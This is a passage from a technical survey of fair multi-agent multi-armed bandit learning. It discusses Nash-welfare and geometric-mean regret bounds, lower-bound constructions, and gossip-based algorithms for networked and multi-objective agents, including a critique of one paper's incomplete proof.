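In this model, a single learner plays one arm for everyone and sees all the agents' rewards, so the agents don't need to communicate. Hossain and colleagues adapt the UCB rule to choose probabilities and prove that regret, measured as lost Nash welfare, is of order √T. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) gives a computationally efficient version with regret of order √(NKT) + NK, up to logarithms.

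These bounds can be much weaker than the similar-looking bounds for an ordinary bandit, because the product of many rewards is tiny. In the example with ten agents, the highest possible product is 0.0012. A learner that achieved no welfare would have a regret of only 12 after 10,000 rounds, while √(NKT) is 447. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound would guarantee nothing for the first 14 million rounds.

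*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) avoids this problem by using the geometric mean, the N-th root of the product. The geometric mean has the same optimum as the product when expected rewards are fixed, but it stays on the scale of a single agent's reward. In the example, it is 0.51.

### Why a nonlinear objective is harder to learn

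The geometric mean makes learning much slower. Zhang and colleagues prove regret of order K^(2/N) T^((N−1)/N), up to logarithms, and show that no algorithm can lower the exponent of T. For ten agents and two arms, the bound on average regret per round is about 0.29 after a million rounds and 0.07 after a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to changes in rewards near zero. Suppose nine of ten agents always receive a reward of 1. Raising the tenth agent's expected reward from 0 to 0.0001 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.40, but raises the average by only 0.00001. Small errors in estimating an agent's reward can therefore cause large errors in the objective.

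Zhang and colleagues' lower bound uses this sensitivity. One instance of their construction has ten arms, 10,000 rounds and ten agents, nine of which receive 1 from every arm. The tenth agent receives an expected reward of 0.001 from one arm and always receives 0 from the others. If every reward is either 0 or 1, a learner that divides its pulls evenly will see the tenth agent receive a reward only once on average. Until that happens, the learner loses 0.10 per round under the geometric mean, so its expected regret over all 10,000 rounds is about 650. Yet the tenth agent misses only about six units of reward in total. Whether this difficulty matters in practice depends on whether such small improvements for one agent are worth so much.

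Their upper bound relies on confidence intervals that narrow when an arm's average reward is close to zero. With ordinary intervals, the same analysis would give a power of (2N − 1)/(2N), which is 0.95 instead of 0.9 for ten agents.

For adversarial rewards, learning can be impossible. In Zhang and colleagues' proof there are two arms, and one of two agents always receives 1. The other agent's rewards from the two arms are random, with these probabilities in two possible worlds:

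| | Neither arm pays | Only arm 2 pays | Only arm 1 pays | Both arms pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second world | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In both worlds, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.5. A learner that sees only the arm it plays cannot tell the worlds apart. But the geometric mean in each round depends on what both arms would have given, and the best probability of playing arm 1 is 0.20 in the first world and 0.31 in the second. Any algorithm must lose about 0.0005 per round in at least one of them. This loss is only about 5 over 10,000 rounds, but it grows linearly with T. If the objective were the average, the learner could play arm 2, which is best in both worlds.

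The result also depends on applying the geometric mean in every round. If an arm rewards only one of two agents in odd rounds and only the other in even rounds, the geometric mean of their rewards is always zero, although both agents do equally well over time. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work by Busa-Fekete and colleagues applied a welfare function to total rewards instead.

A learner can achieve regret of order √(KT log T) against an adversary if it sees the reward every arm would have given each agent. This bound does not depend on the number of agents, and it holds for any concave welfare function that never falls when an agent's reward rises.

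### Fairness in a network

Agents can compute some nonlinear objectives by communicating only with their neighbours. They can find the lowest of their estimates for an arm by repeatedly passing on the smallest value they have received, and the geometric mean by using gossip to average the logarithms of their estimates. Choosing probabilities for the arms is harder, because each agent needs to know how every other agent values every arm. In general, with N agents and K arms, each message then contains NK numbers instead of K.

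*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* extends this problem to rewards with several components, such as the speed and reliability of a radio channel. As in Liu and colleagues' model, the agents have different expected rewards and communicate over random links.

The first of its two goals does not require the agents to weigh the components against each other. An arm is Pareto optimal if no other arm has a network-average reward that is at least as high in every component and higher in one. If three arms have average rewards of (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.6), the first two are Pareto optimal and the third is not, so playing the third adds 0.1 to the regret. An agent that always plays the first arm therefore has no regret, even if most agents care more about the second component.

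In the algorithm for this goal, agents track the network average of each component by gossip and add a confidence radius. They then pick at random among the arms that look Pareto optimal. The paper gives a regret bound of order log T, but the proof is incomplete. It requires the radius to fall below half of an arm's gap, and it drops the constant 2√N/(1 − √p) from the radius to meet this condition. Here p is the probability that a link works. In the paper's simulation, with eight agents and p = 0.8, the constant is about 54, while rewards lie between 0 and 1.

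The constant does not affect which arms the agents play, because it is the same for every arm and component. In practice, the agents use only the rest of the radius, which covers noise but not gossip error. This explains how the algorithm could do well in simulation, where it had lower regret over 150,000 rounds than both an adapted version of Gossip Successive Elimination and agents that did not communicate.

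The second goal is Nash welfare, which is the product of the agents' values for the network's average reward vector. Each agent's value comes from applying its own known weights to the vector's components. This goal takes the agents' different preferences into account but treats differences between their local rewards as noise to average out. When an agent sees a reward vector, it also calculates what the reward would be worth to each neighbour it can currently reach, and the agents gossip these values.

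For a fixed set of agents and arms, the regret bound grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The paper calls this rate unavoidable when agents have different rewards, but it does not prove a lower bound, and its argument suggests that a slower growth rate is possible. The last step of the proof adds two terms of order n log T and T/√n, where n is a threshold that can be chosen freely. The paper sets n = √T, which gives T^(3/4). Setting n = T^(2/3) would give T^(2/3) log T, provided that the rest of the proof holds.

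The agents could also use their data better by gossiping the average reward vectors and applying everyone's weights afterwards, because each agent's value for an arm is a weighted sum of the components. With D components, each message would contain KD numbers instead of NK, and every pull would improve the estimates for all agents instead of only for the neighbours within reach.

The simulation for this goal used four agents, five arms and two components over 1,500 rounds, with each link working half the time. Regret levelled off with the full algorithm but kept growing when agents did not gossip or did not calculate their neighbours' values. Both steps are necessary in this design because agents that skip either one estimate the wrong averages.
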